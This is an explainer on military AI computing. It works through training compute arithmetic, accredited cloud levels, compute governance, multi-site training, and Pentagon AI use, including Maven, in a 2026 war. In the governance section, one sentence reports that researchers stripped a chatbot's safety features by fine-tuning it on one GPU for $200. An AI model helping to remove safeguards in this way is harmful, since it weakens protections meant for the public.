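# Computing power for military AI: how armed forces get it, and how the rules differ from those for commercial and civilian computing

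## Computing power, cloud services and the three sets of rules

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on large numbers of specialised computer chips. An armed force that wants to build or use these systems can buy its own machines, rent capacity from a commercial cloud company or, in an emergency, use legal powers to require suppliers to fill its orders first. Governments apply different rules to armed forces that need computing power, companies that develop AI for sale and scientists who use publicly funded supercomputers.

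### Compute, chips and clusters

The usual word for processing capacity in AI is "compute". Some writers use it to mean the number of calculations a task needs, and others the number a machine can do each second. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) uses a separate unit for each meaning. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the number of FLOPs measures the size of a job. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a machine.

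Training the largest AI models takes a very large amount of computation. In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they knew of no public model whose training had taken 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

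Developers do work on this scale with accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on a screen. The H100, a common model from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at the reduced numerical precision that is sufficient for AI work. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers link thousands through a fast network into a cluster that can work on a single job. The chips are usually in one building, because sending data over longer distances slows the work. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling.

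Pretraining means building a model from scratch. The developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever the model makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. A model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry can recognise an unfamiliar poem in that style and write a new one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The data, staff and compute for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

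Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it further on narrower data. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiology images, for example, so that it reads scans better. Fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, though *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that Swift, a small robotics model, took about twice as much compute to fine-tune as to pretrain.

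Inference means running a finished model. When someone asks for help planning a trip, for example, the model draws on what it has learnt about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Newer "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per request. An armed force may need only a modest cluster to adapt and run somebody else's model for a limited number of users, but pretraining a leading model takes a machine that very few organisations have.

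### What a cloud provider sells

Most AI developers rent their compute from cloud providers, which own data centres and sell the use of them over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, describes three forms of this service. The customer can buy a finished application, such as web-based email, or a platform on which to install its own programs. It can also rent infrastructure, meaning processing, storage and networks on which it can run whatever software it likes. Training a model usually requires infrastructure.

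Cloud capacity is "elastic" when customers can add more at short notice, give it back when the work is done and pay only for what they have used. The provider pools its hardware among many customers and moves it between them as their needs rise and fall, so elasticity depends on sharing, though the supply often looks unlimited to the customer. Elasticity is also limited for accelerators. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. A cloud can also be private, which Mell and Grance define as being for the exclusive use of a single organisation, whoever owns the hardware and wherever it is. A cloud with fewer users has less idle capacity for any of them to borrow.

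Sharing is also the main reason secret data cannot go on an ordinary cloud. Other customers' programs may run on the same hardware, the customer seldom knows exactly where its data sits, and users may connect over the internet. Armed forces therefore grade information by secrecy and require official approval, called accreditation, before a system may hold a given grade. The US Department of Defense has four grades for cloud services, called Impact Levels. They appear in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk data, which may share a cloud with commercial customers and the public. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret, with separate rules for anything higher. At Level 6 the provider must use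 entirely dedicated infrastructure, separate from its other systems, and users reach it through the department's Secret network or other approved circuits. A system with no connection to the public internet or to less secret networks is called air-gapped. Approval takes two steps. DISA first gives a service a provisional authorisation, and an official for the military user then accepts the risk of putting that user's data there by granting an authority to operate (ATO). Amazon's cloud subsidiary, AWS, is approved at Level 2 for its ordinary US regions, at Levels 4 and 5 for a government cloud, and at Level 6 for a separate Secret Region.

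### Governing AI through its hardware

Because large-scale AI needs so much hardware, governments can influence it by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power, an approach called compute governance. Its founding statement is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, whose nineteen contributors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They credit a 2018 work by T. Hwang with making the point earlier, but later proposals have largely adopted the 2024 paper's terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, bases its case for locating AI chips on that paper's argument.

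Developing AI requires data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. A trained model is nearly as easy to share. But chips are physical objects, and capacity that one user is occupying is unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

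- **Detectable.** A large cluster needs a data centre that may cover several football fields, with matching supplies of power and cooling. Satellite images can often reveal such a site. They cannot reveal what the machines inside are working on, and a determined government could build underground.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if need be by cutting off its network or power. The US government had no such hold over the RSA encryption algorithm, which it tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.
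- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking capacity. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team with anything like the same precision.
- **Made by few firms.** In 2024 one manufacturer, TSMC, produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only one company, ASML, knew how to make. Nvidia dominated the design of data-centre GPUs.

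A government can use these properties in three ways. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing powerful AI and on what scale. Cloud providers might report very large customers, or an international registry might record each advanced chip and its owner. *Allocation* means changing who gets compute. A state can subsidise researchers who could not pay the market price, deny chips to a rival, or pool money with other states for a shared machine. *Enforcement* means preventing or punishing violations of the rules. In the simplest case, a cloud provider cuts off a customer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the cloud provider as a go-between that can secure systems, keep records, verify compliance and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. More ambitious proposals involve altering the chips so that they could not join large clusters without permission or would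 stop working when a digital licence expired.

These ideas differ widely in maturity. Subsidies and export restrictions already existed when the paper appeared, whereas Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through modified hardware highly speculative. They also disagreed among themselves about which measures, if any, were desirable. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that the main policies relying on hardware controls assumed, without demonstrating it, that those controls were technically feasible. The four properties therefore establish that governments can use computing power to influence AI, but not how much control it would give them, which nobody has yet shown for the newer devices.

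One objection to regulating compute is the risk of abuse. A regulator with a view into every large data centre could expose trade secrets or private information, and a government that controls access to compute could favour its friends. Sastry and colleagues would limit this danger by regulating only data-centre AI chips, not consumer hardware. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

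The other kind concerns effectiveness. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The paper responds that the most capable models will still need the largest clusters, so the leading developers will remain visible even as older abilities spread. That response depends partly on training staying in a few big sites. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought it technically infeasible to train a model across many scattered machines. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that decentralised methods, along with techniques for training a small model on a larger one's output, had reduced many projects' reliance on large central facilities.

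Some consequential systems needed little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. Researchers have also removed the safety features of a published chatbot, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, by fine-tuning it on one GPU for $200.

This last weakness matters for armed forces. Sastry and colleagues say compute governance would probably miss some small-scale uses, such as specialised military AI, and warn that disclosing information about military data centres may be especially sensitive. Their framework therefore suits a company training a very large general-purpose model much better than a defence ministry running a specialised model on a closed network.

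### Who decides, and what they ask in return

Commercial developers pay for computing power, and the firms that sell chips or rent out cloud capacity decide who gets access. Governments may add duties, such as identity checks on customers or reports on very large training runs, and they can also forbid a sale.

On publicly funded civilian machines, administrators decide who is eligible and how much computing time each project receives, and in return they ask for work that serves the purpose of the public funding. Users have limited say. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about one public research resource, which has an advisory structure but lets administrators, rather than the community of users, set eligibility and allocation. Price matters less than in the commercial market, and a scientist with a good proposal can get time on a machine that no university department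 could afford.

When armed forces acquire computing power, the government decides for itself, through defence budgets and contracts, and mainly requires that the system have security accreditation. Some laws on commercial AI contain a military exemption, a clause that excludes defence or national-security uses. The remaining checks are mostly internal to the state. In the United States, for example, a defence official judges whether military data will be safe on a cloud service and accepts the risk of placing it there. This review has a different aim from a report to an outside regulator on the size or purpose of a training run.

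The three groups can use the same hardware. DISA expects even a cloud for Secret data to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service, running on separate machines. One company may therefore run nearly identical clusters for a chatbot developer, a university laboratory and an air force, under different rules for each.

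## Why training a large model needs many machines at once

### The arithmetic of a training run

Two numbers largely determine how much computation a training run takes: the size of the model and the amount of data it learns from. Developers give the size as a count of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths inside the model. They measure text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

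C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which count as two FLOP. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, counts them the same way. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four FLOP and brings the total to six. The rule ignores some smaller costs, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only those in use.

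Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. This is realistic for a model of that size, since Epoch AI puts Meta's Llama 3 70B, which also has 70 billion parameters, at just under 10^25 FLOP.

A second formula turns the total into time:

t = C ÷ (n × p × u)

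Here t is the time in seconds, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u the utilisation, the share of peak speed that does useful work. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so u is well below 1. The calculations below assume that u is 40 per cent.

The peak speeds on Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 are twice what ordinary training can use. The sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 SXM, the version common in large clusters, and 1,671 trillion for the H100 NVL, which plugs into more ordinary servers. Both figures are for BFLOAT16, a 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. The chips reach these speeds only on "sparse" calculations, where they can skip numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, labels the same figures "w/ sparsity". Ordinary training does not have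 that pattern, so its peaks are about 989 and 835 trillion FLOP/s.

With these values, 10,000 H100 SXM chips do about 4×10^18 useful FLOP each second and finish the example training run in 18 days. One chip would need about 505 years.

The US Department of Defense's supercomputing programme, HPCMP, has bought two machines for the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio and expected them to enter service in 2026. According to HPCMP's *Two New Supercomputers at AFRL DoD Supercomputing Resource Center*, the smaller one has 40,960 ordinary processor cores and 16 H100 NVL GPUs. Those 16 GPUs would need about 37 years to train the example model, again at 40 per cent utilisation. The larger machine has 48 GPUs, which would need about 12 years. Both machines consist mostly of general-purpose processors, which suit physics simulations. Their GPUs could still run a finished model of this size, because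 its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and would fit on two H100 NVLs with 94 gigabytes apiece.

A developer can use fewer chips and train for longer than 18 days, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later, with better ones, could overtake the slow run. Finishing the example run in nine months would require about 670 H100s, which is far fewer than 10,000 but many times what either Air Force machine has.

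### The largest runs of 2026

The example is a modest model by current standards. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The estimate was about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times the figure in the example.

Other leading models seem to have needed far less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in early December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The statement covers some models that advanced the state of the art. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company's largest models could still have used more, because McCandlish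 said only "most".

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6.3×10^24 | 18 days | 670 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 9.6 months | 10,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4×10^26 | 7.5 years | 100,000 |

The last row is uncertain. Epoch AI gives its most reliable estimates a margin of a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones a factor of 31. About half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest, have no estimate at all, which makes any law that sets a threshold in FLOP harder to apply. The trend is clearer than the individual estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis,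 Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If all of it could work on one job at 40 per cent utilisation, it could do the amount of computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra in about 18 days.

### Splitting one job among thousands of chips

The time formula adds the chips' speeds together. This is accurate only when a fast network lets the chips work in step, because of how engineers divide the job among them.

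An H100 SXM has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the example's 140 gigabytes of parameters. Training also has to store corrections and a running record for each parameter, which typically brings the total to about 1.1 terabytes. No single chip can hold that, so engineers divide the model itself in two ways. *Tensor parallelism* splits the multiplications within each layer among several chips, which must combine their results before the next layer can begin. These chips exchange data many times in every step, so engineers usually keep them in one server, where Nvidia's own link carries 900 gigabytes a second. *Pipeline parallelism* gives successive layers to different groups of chips, which pass work along as on an assembly line. The chips exchange less data this way, but some groups stand idle while the line fills and empties.

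A model divided in these two ways might occupy a few dozen chips. To use thousands, engineers add *data parallelism*, making many copies of the divided model and giving each copy different text. Once every copy has processed its share, the copies average their corrections, known as gradients, and all make the same change to their parameters before the next step begins.

If each step of the example run covers 16 million tokens, the run has about 940,000 steps, each lasting 1.7 seconds on 10,000 chips. Every step ends with a data exchange across the whole cluster. *Mycroft* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing faults in such exchanges, reports that they usually have to move gigabytes of data within hundreds of milliseconds. No copy of the model can start the next step until the slowest copy has finished, so one faulty chip can delay the other 9,999.

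Training across many machines gets harder as the distance between them grows. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that fills several neighbouring buildings. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long across racks, 15 times across zones of a building and 30 times across buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building and sends data between buildings only to average gradients.

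Sites in different cities face a tighter limit on how much data they can exchange. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, calculates that one wavelength of light on a conventional 1,000-kilometre optical link carries about 52 billion 16-bit values a second. Sending one gradient for each of 70 billion parameters would take 1.3 seconds, and returning the average would take just as long. If the chips waited for both transfers at every step, the 18-day run would last about 48 days. An operator could shorten the wait by using more wavelengths or overlapping the transfers with other work, but would need the link capacity for the whole run.

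### Failures and checkpoints

A single chip rarely fails, but a job that stops whenever any of its chips fails will stop more often as the number of chips grows. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, recounts that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. That is one every three hours for the cluster, or one every six years or so for each chip. At the same rate per chip, the worked example on 10,000 chips would stop about 87 times, roughly once every five hours.

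Developers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the whole state of the run. After a failure they replace the faulty part, reload the last checkpoint and repeat whatever work came after it. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too seldom wastes time on repetition. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a fault-tolerant training method, cites this formula for the interval that keeps the system available for the largest share of the time:

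T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2T_s(T_f + T_r))

T_c is the best interval between checkpoints, T_s is the time to save one, T_f is the average time between failures, and T_r is the time to restart. If saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the cluster in the worked example should save about every 26 minutes. For a cluster that fails every 18 minutes, the interval falls to less than nine minutes.

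Salpekar and colleagues at Meta report that a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, which can leave as little as eight minutes of work in every 18, or 44 per cent. The Llama 3 failure rate, scaled up in proportion to the number of GPUs, would have given one failure every half hour, so the larger cluster failed more often than its size alone explains. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs, cites an estimate that link failures alone would stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

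About 78 per cent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job came from hardware, most often from the GPUs' memory. The 37 cases in which chips produced wrong numbers were the hardest to diagnose. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and some investigations took days. A fault that slows one part of the system slows the whole job. *MCCL* cites measurements showing that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

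Restarting is slow because thousands of chips must reconnect and load their parts of the model. *FFTrainer* (2025), which proposes a faster recovery method, cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took up to 1,000 seconds. Meta's customised software reconnects 98,000 GPUs in about 200 seconds. An operator without a similar engineering team will probably lose more time than Meta does, even on a smaller cluster. On a production cluster of 504 newer Nvidia B200 chips, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that checkpoint loading reached only 21.5 per cent of the storage system's maximum reading speed. Faster storage would not have helped much, because the delay arose in the shared path between the storage and the chips.

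Meta's remedy is to restart only the copy of the model that contains the fault while the other copies keep training. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80 per cent. With this method, a run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size on 100,000 H100s would take about 11 months instead of 20. The evidence that the method doesn't harm the model's quality is weaker, because Meta extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs.

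### Bursts of demand and the choice between renting and buying

A developer's demand for training chips is elastic, but a training job needs a fixed set of chips while it runs. A developer may want 10,000 chips for 18 days and very few for the next two months, a pattern that seems to suit renting from a cloud. The job, however, needs all its chips at once, on one fast network, until it ends. Operators ensure this through "gang scheduling", which starts a job only when its entire set of chips is free. The job can't use 9,000 idle chips in one region and 1,000 in another. The provider has to clear a contiguous block and hold it, so the customer needs a reservation.

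What engineers call an "elastic" training run still needs a large block of chips, but it can shrink a little when some of them fail. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated such a run on 150,000 chips, each failing once a year on average. Dropping the affected slice of the cluster and continuing raised the useful share of chip time from 72 to 88 per cent.

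Whether an organisation should rent that block or own it depends on how many hours a year it would use one. Utilisation now means the share of available hours in which the chips are working, however fast. Buying becomes cheaper than renting above this level:

h = (K ÷ L + r) ÷ P

K is the purchase cost per chip, L the number of hours in its service life, r the running cost per hour and P the hourly rent. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. The site has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, so K is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including buildings. Its power capacity is 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, which costs about 13 cents an hour if electricity is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spheron's rent for an H100 was $2.65 an hour on 17 November 2026. The last column of the table adds 10 per cent of the purchase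 cost each year as a rough allowance for staff, repairs and finance.

| Service life | Break-even, capital and electricity only | Break-even with the 10 per cent allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 77% of hours | 98% of hours |
| 4 years | 59% of hours | 80% of hours |
| 5 years | 48% of hours | 69% of hours |

The worked example takes 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11.7 million to rent. Buying ten thousand chips would cost $500 million. On the more favourable assumption, the owner would have to complete 46 such runs over four years to break even, or nearly one a month. Few organisations train new models that often. An owner can use the chips between runs for experiments, fine-tuning and inference, or share the cluster with other users. Experiments can take up a lot of time. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up only a small part of developers' spending on research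 computing, though it has figures for just three companies.

These prices are only a rough guide for a defence ministry. One vendor's hourly rate for single GPUs may differ a lot from a quotation for 10,000 of them on one network. A ministry that built a small, guarded site would probably pay more than $50,000 per chip, which would raise the break-even point. But secret data would need an accredited rental service, and if that charged more, buying would pay off sooner. Spheron's lower "spot" price of $2.20 is little use for a large run, because providers can normally take spot chips back at short notice, and losing a few would stop the job.

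### Training across several sites

A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is designed to train a model on chips that are far apart. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps, perhaps 50 or 500. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and apply the result as one large correction to a shared model, from which they all start again. In the worked example, if the sites exchanged updates every 50 steps, the 2.7 seconds of transfers over a long-distance link would occur once every 85 seconds. The run would take about 3 per cent longer, whereas exchanging updates at every step more than doubled its length.

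Small experiments suggest that models lose little quality when machines exchange data less often during training. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared one such method, DiLoCo, with standard training on a language model. It measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). With two machines, standard training reached a perplexity of 34.1 and moved 200,000 gigabytes. DiLoCo reached 35.4 with an exchange every 128 steps and moved 94 gigabytes. With an exchange every 512 steps, its perplexity rose to 36.4. With four machines, DiLoCo at 128 steps did slightly better than standard training.

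Results on larger models are encouraging but less complete. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers have successfully pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters using up to 500 times less communication, but that they have mostly compared how well the models predict text and seldom tested them on practical tasks after fine-tuning. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that the method can match or beat standard training for the same compute, but that averaging infrequent updates loses some of what each site has learnt. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper does test practical tasks, on text and images, and finds results comparable to those of standard training.

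The method in that paper also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, provided there are enough of them, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. A failure therefore halts only one site. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional run that could continue with fewer chips after a fault used 40 per cent of its chip time productively, while a run divided among 16 groups used 86 per cent. The simulated chips failed nearly six times as often as Meta's did during the Llama 3 run, so the gain on real hardware would probably be smaller. The actual training runs used only thousands of chips.

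Reddy's simulations suggest that the links between sites need not be exceptional either. On a tiny model, five bits per value were enough instead of the usual 16, which tripled the number of values a link could carry, and sites could miss 2 per cent of the exchanges with little effect on the result. However, a few bits that set the scale of each block of values had to arrive intact, because even rare errors in them ruined the run. The only language model Reddy trained from scratch had 70 million parameters, and its training stopped early, so the precision that a large model needs late in training remains unknown.

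Commercial developers already train models across sites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were each trained on multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But both companies own or rent some of the world's largest data centres, and they spread the work because one very large cluster was no longer enough. Their example is weak evidence on whether many small clusters could replace a large one.

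Spreading a training run over several sites does not reduce the number of operations it needs. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 740 machines like the Air Force's 16-chip one, even if they lost nothing in communication. Finishing in nine months would take about 50 machines. Each has 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for the 1.1 terabytes needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model, but not for a model ten times larger. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports that the method has matched standard training on a common text collection with eight copies of the model, far fewer than 50 sites would need.

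The objection therefore shows that training does not need a single site, but it still needs thousands of chips. This matters most to an organisation that already has several clusters of a few hundred accelerators each. An armed force in that position could plausibly train a model like the one in the worked example without building a new data centre, if it could secure the links between its sites and keep every cluster free for the same months.

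## What armed forces use AI computing for

Armed forces use AI computing for pretraining, fine-tuning, simulation, image and video analysis, and inference with language models. Pretraining is the largest single job, and the inference load grows with the number of users.

### Training models on secret data

The US Department of Defense has indicated roughly how much computing power some of this work needs. Cameron Stanley, the head of its AI office, told Congress in May 2026 that it plans an AI Arsenal of data centres in three sizes (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). The largest, of 100 megawatts or more, would pretrain general-purpose models on classified data from across the government. A 100-megawatt site could power about 62,500 H100s at 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Amazon's Indiana site. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could train the 70-billion-parameter example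 in three days and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 47 days, but a run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would take more than 14 months.

Pretraining data of this kind would be very secret, and so would the finished model, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. Demand for computing is easy to foresee because developers plan training runs months ahead.

Fine-tuning needs much less computing power. Stanley assigns it to regional centres of 10 megawatts or more, which would adapt models to the military equipment in the Indo-Pacific or to dialects in communications intercepted in the Middle East. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 books, takes 4.2×10^20 FLOP. Even the Air Force machine with 16 GPUs could do that in about 22 hours. But the need can arise quickly when a crisis begins in a region for which nobody has prepared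 a model.

Secrecy has restricted fine-tuning more than a shortage of computing power has. In March 2026, commercial models on US classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. The department was then discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models, according to The Decoder, which cited MIT Technology Review. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see any of it. It planned to test the idea on unclassified data first.

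### Simulation, images and video

Simulation lets a force try out tactics many times without moving troops. One US project, Ender's Foundry, uses data from live exercises to develop new tactics and to improve how people and machines work together. Stanley gave no figure for the project's compute, so its ranking by size is a guess. Separate simulated battles do not need to exchange data, so they can run on machines in different places and wait when more urgent work comes up. The exercise data may be secret because they show how a force intends to fight.

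Video can't wait in the same way. In the Maven Smart System, a planning and targeting platform built by the company Palantir, vision models find possible targets in live drone and satellite images and draw a box around each one. The volume of images is far beyond what people can watch. A single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day's pictures from one company's satellites, as that company's technology chief told the think tank behind CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

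A vision model is usually much smaller than a language model, but it has to process many frames a second. If it needs a trillion FLOP per frame and each camera sends 30 frames a second, an H100 working at 10 per cent of its peak speed could handle about three cameras, and a thousand cameras would need about 300 chips. The load rises with the number of aircraft in the air, so it can jump on the first day of a war. Much of the footage is classified, and some has to stay near the front because the link home may fail. Stanley's plan therefore includes portable units of up to one megawatt that can work without a connection.

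### Language models in the war with Iran

Maven also contains language models, which answer questions in plain English and look for patterns among thousands of detections. US forces used it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In a speech that May, Stanley said they had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He also said "agentic workflows" used 894 million tokens a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. In such a workflow, a model carries out a series of steps with little human direction, such as collecting reports and drafting a plan from them.

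The target count agrees with a White House accounting of 8 April, which the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites. Other figures are less clear. Stanley told Congress that the number of users had risen fourfold and daily "AI data consumption" eightfold. In the speech, however, the fourfold rise was in "network utilization", which could grow without new users. He did not explain what counts as data consumption.

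A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026) that use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from month to month on classified networks and by 38 per cent on unclassified ones. Daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point. The daily peak had risen by 4,425 per cent, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million and suggests that wartime demand for language models can grow more than fortyfold.

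None of these figures measures accuracy. On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a school killed at least 175 people, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. More computing power alone would not have corrected that intelligence.

### Language models in the office

Office use involves many more people. GenAI.mil, a portal the department opened in December 2025, offers commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Its models are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff use them for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Demand probably follows office hours and grows as more staff start using the tools.

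Stanley counted 1.2 million users in May 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at 1.7 million, with about half a million using the models almost every day. Mazol said that when the Trump administration took office in 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on models that its own laboratories had made. Two days after he spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from a senior official. Mazol's figure and the senior official's are hard to reconcile unless they counted different groups or Mazol's was already old.

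Office and operational uses of AI also increasingly overlap. Maven is now used for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), twice the number Stanley gave in May.

### Is compute the bottleneck?

"Compute is a bottleneck," Stanley said in his May speech. The token counts allow a rough check. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The average speed required is therefore:

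F = 2 × N × T ÷ 86,400

F is the speed in FLOP/s, N the number of active parameters (those used for each token), T the number of tokens a day, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. For 894 million tokens a day and a model with 100 billion active parameters, F is about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. An H100 at 10 per cent utilisation does about 10^14 FLOP/s, so 21 would be enough. The low utilisation allows for chips that sit idle between requests or wait for data from memory.

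The table repeats the calculation for heavier use and for a model ten times larger. The third row uses Breaking Defense's figure of up to 250,000 tokens a day for a heavy user, such as someone writing software with AI. The last row assumes that all three million potential users use tokens at the rate Maven reached on its busiest day, about 400,000 for each of its 50,000 users.

| Use | Tokens a day | H100s, 100 billion active parameters | H100s, 1 trillion active parameters |
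|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic workflows in the Iran war | 894 million | 21 | 210 |
| Maven's peak day | 20 billion | 470 | 4,700 |
| 500,000 heavy office users (hypothetical) | 125 billion | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Three million people at Maven's peak rate (hypothetical) | 1.2 trillion | 28,000 | 280,000 |

These figures are averages over a whole day, but staff planning a strike can't wait for quieter hours. If the busiest hour carried four times the average load, Maven would have needed about 1,900 chips on its peak day instead of 470. The calculation also omits video, and long documents take more computing per token than the formula assumes.

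Separate networks also add to the total. Mazol said that the department would extend the leading commercial models from its unclassified network to those for Secret, Top Secret and special-access data. Idle chips on one network can't take work from another, so each network needs enough chips for its own peak. Loading a model with a trillion parameters takes 25 H100s, at two bytes per parameter. Keeping three such models loaded on each of four networks would take 300 chips, even before they handled any queries.

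Even with these additions, the wartime text load looks small compared with the commercial supply. At the Spheron price of November 2026, renting 470 H100s would cost about $30,000 a day. The shortage was therefore probably of chips inside accredited systems on classified networks, rather than of chips in general. Stanley's remarks support this reading. He wanted more capacity at every classification level and listed authorities to operate among the "bureaucratic roadblocks". CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for the department's technology, has also said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a great deal of work.

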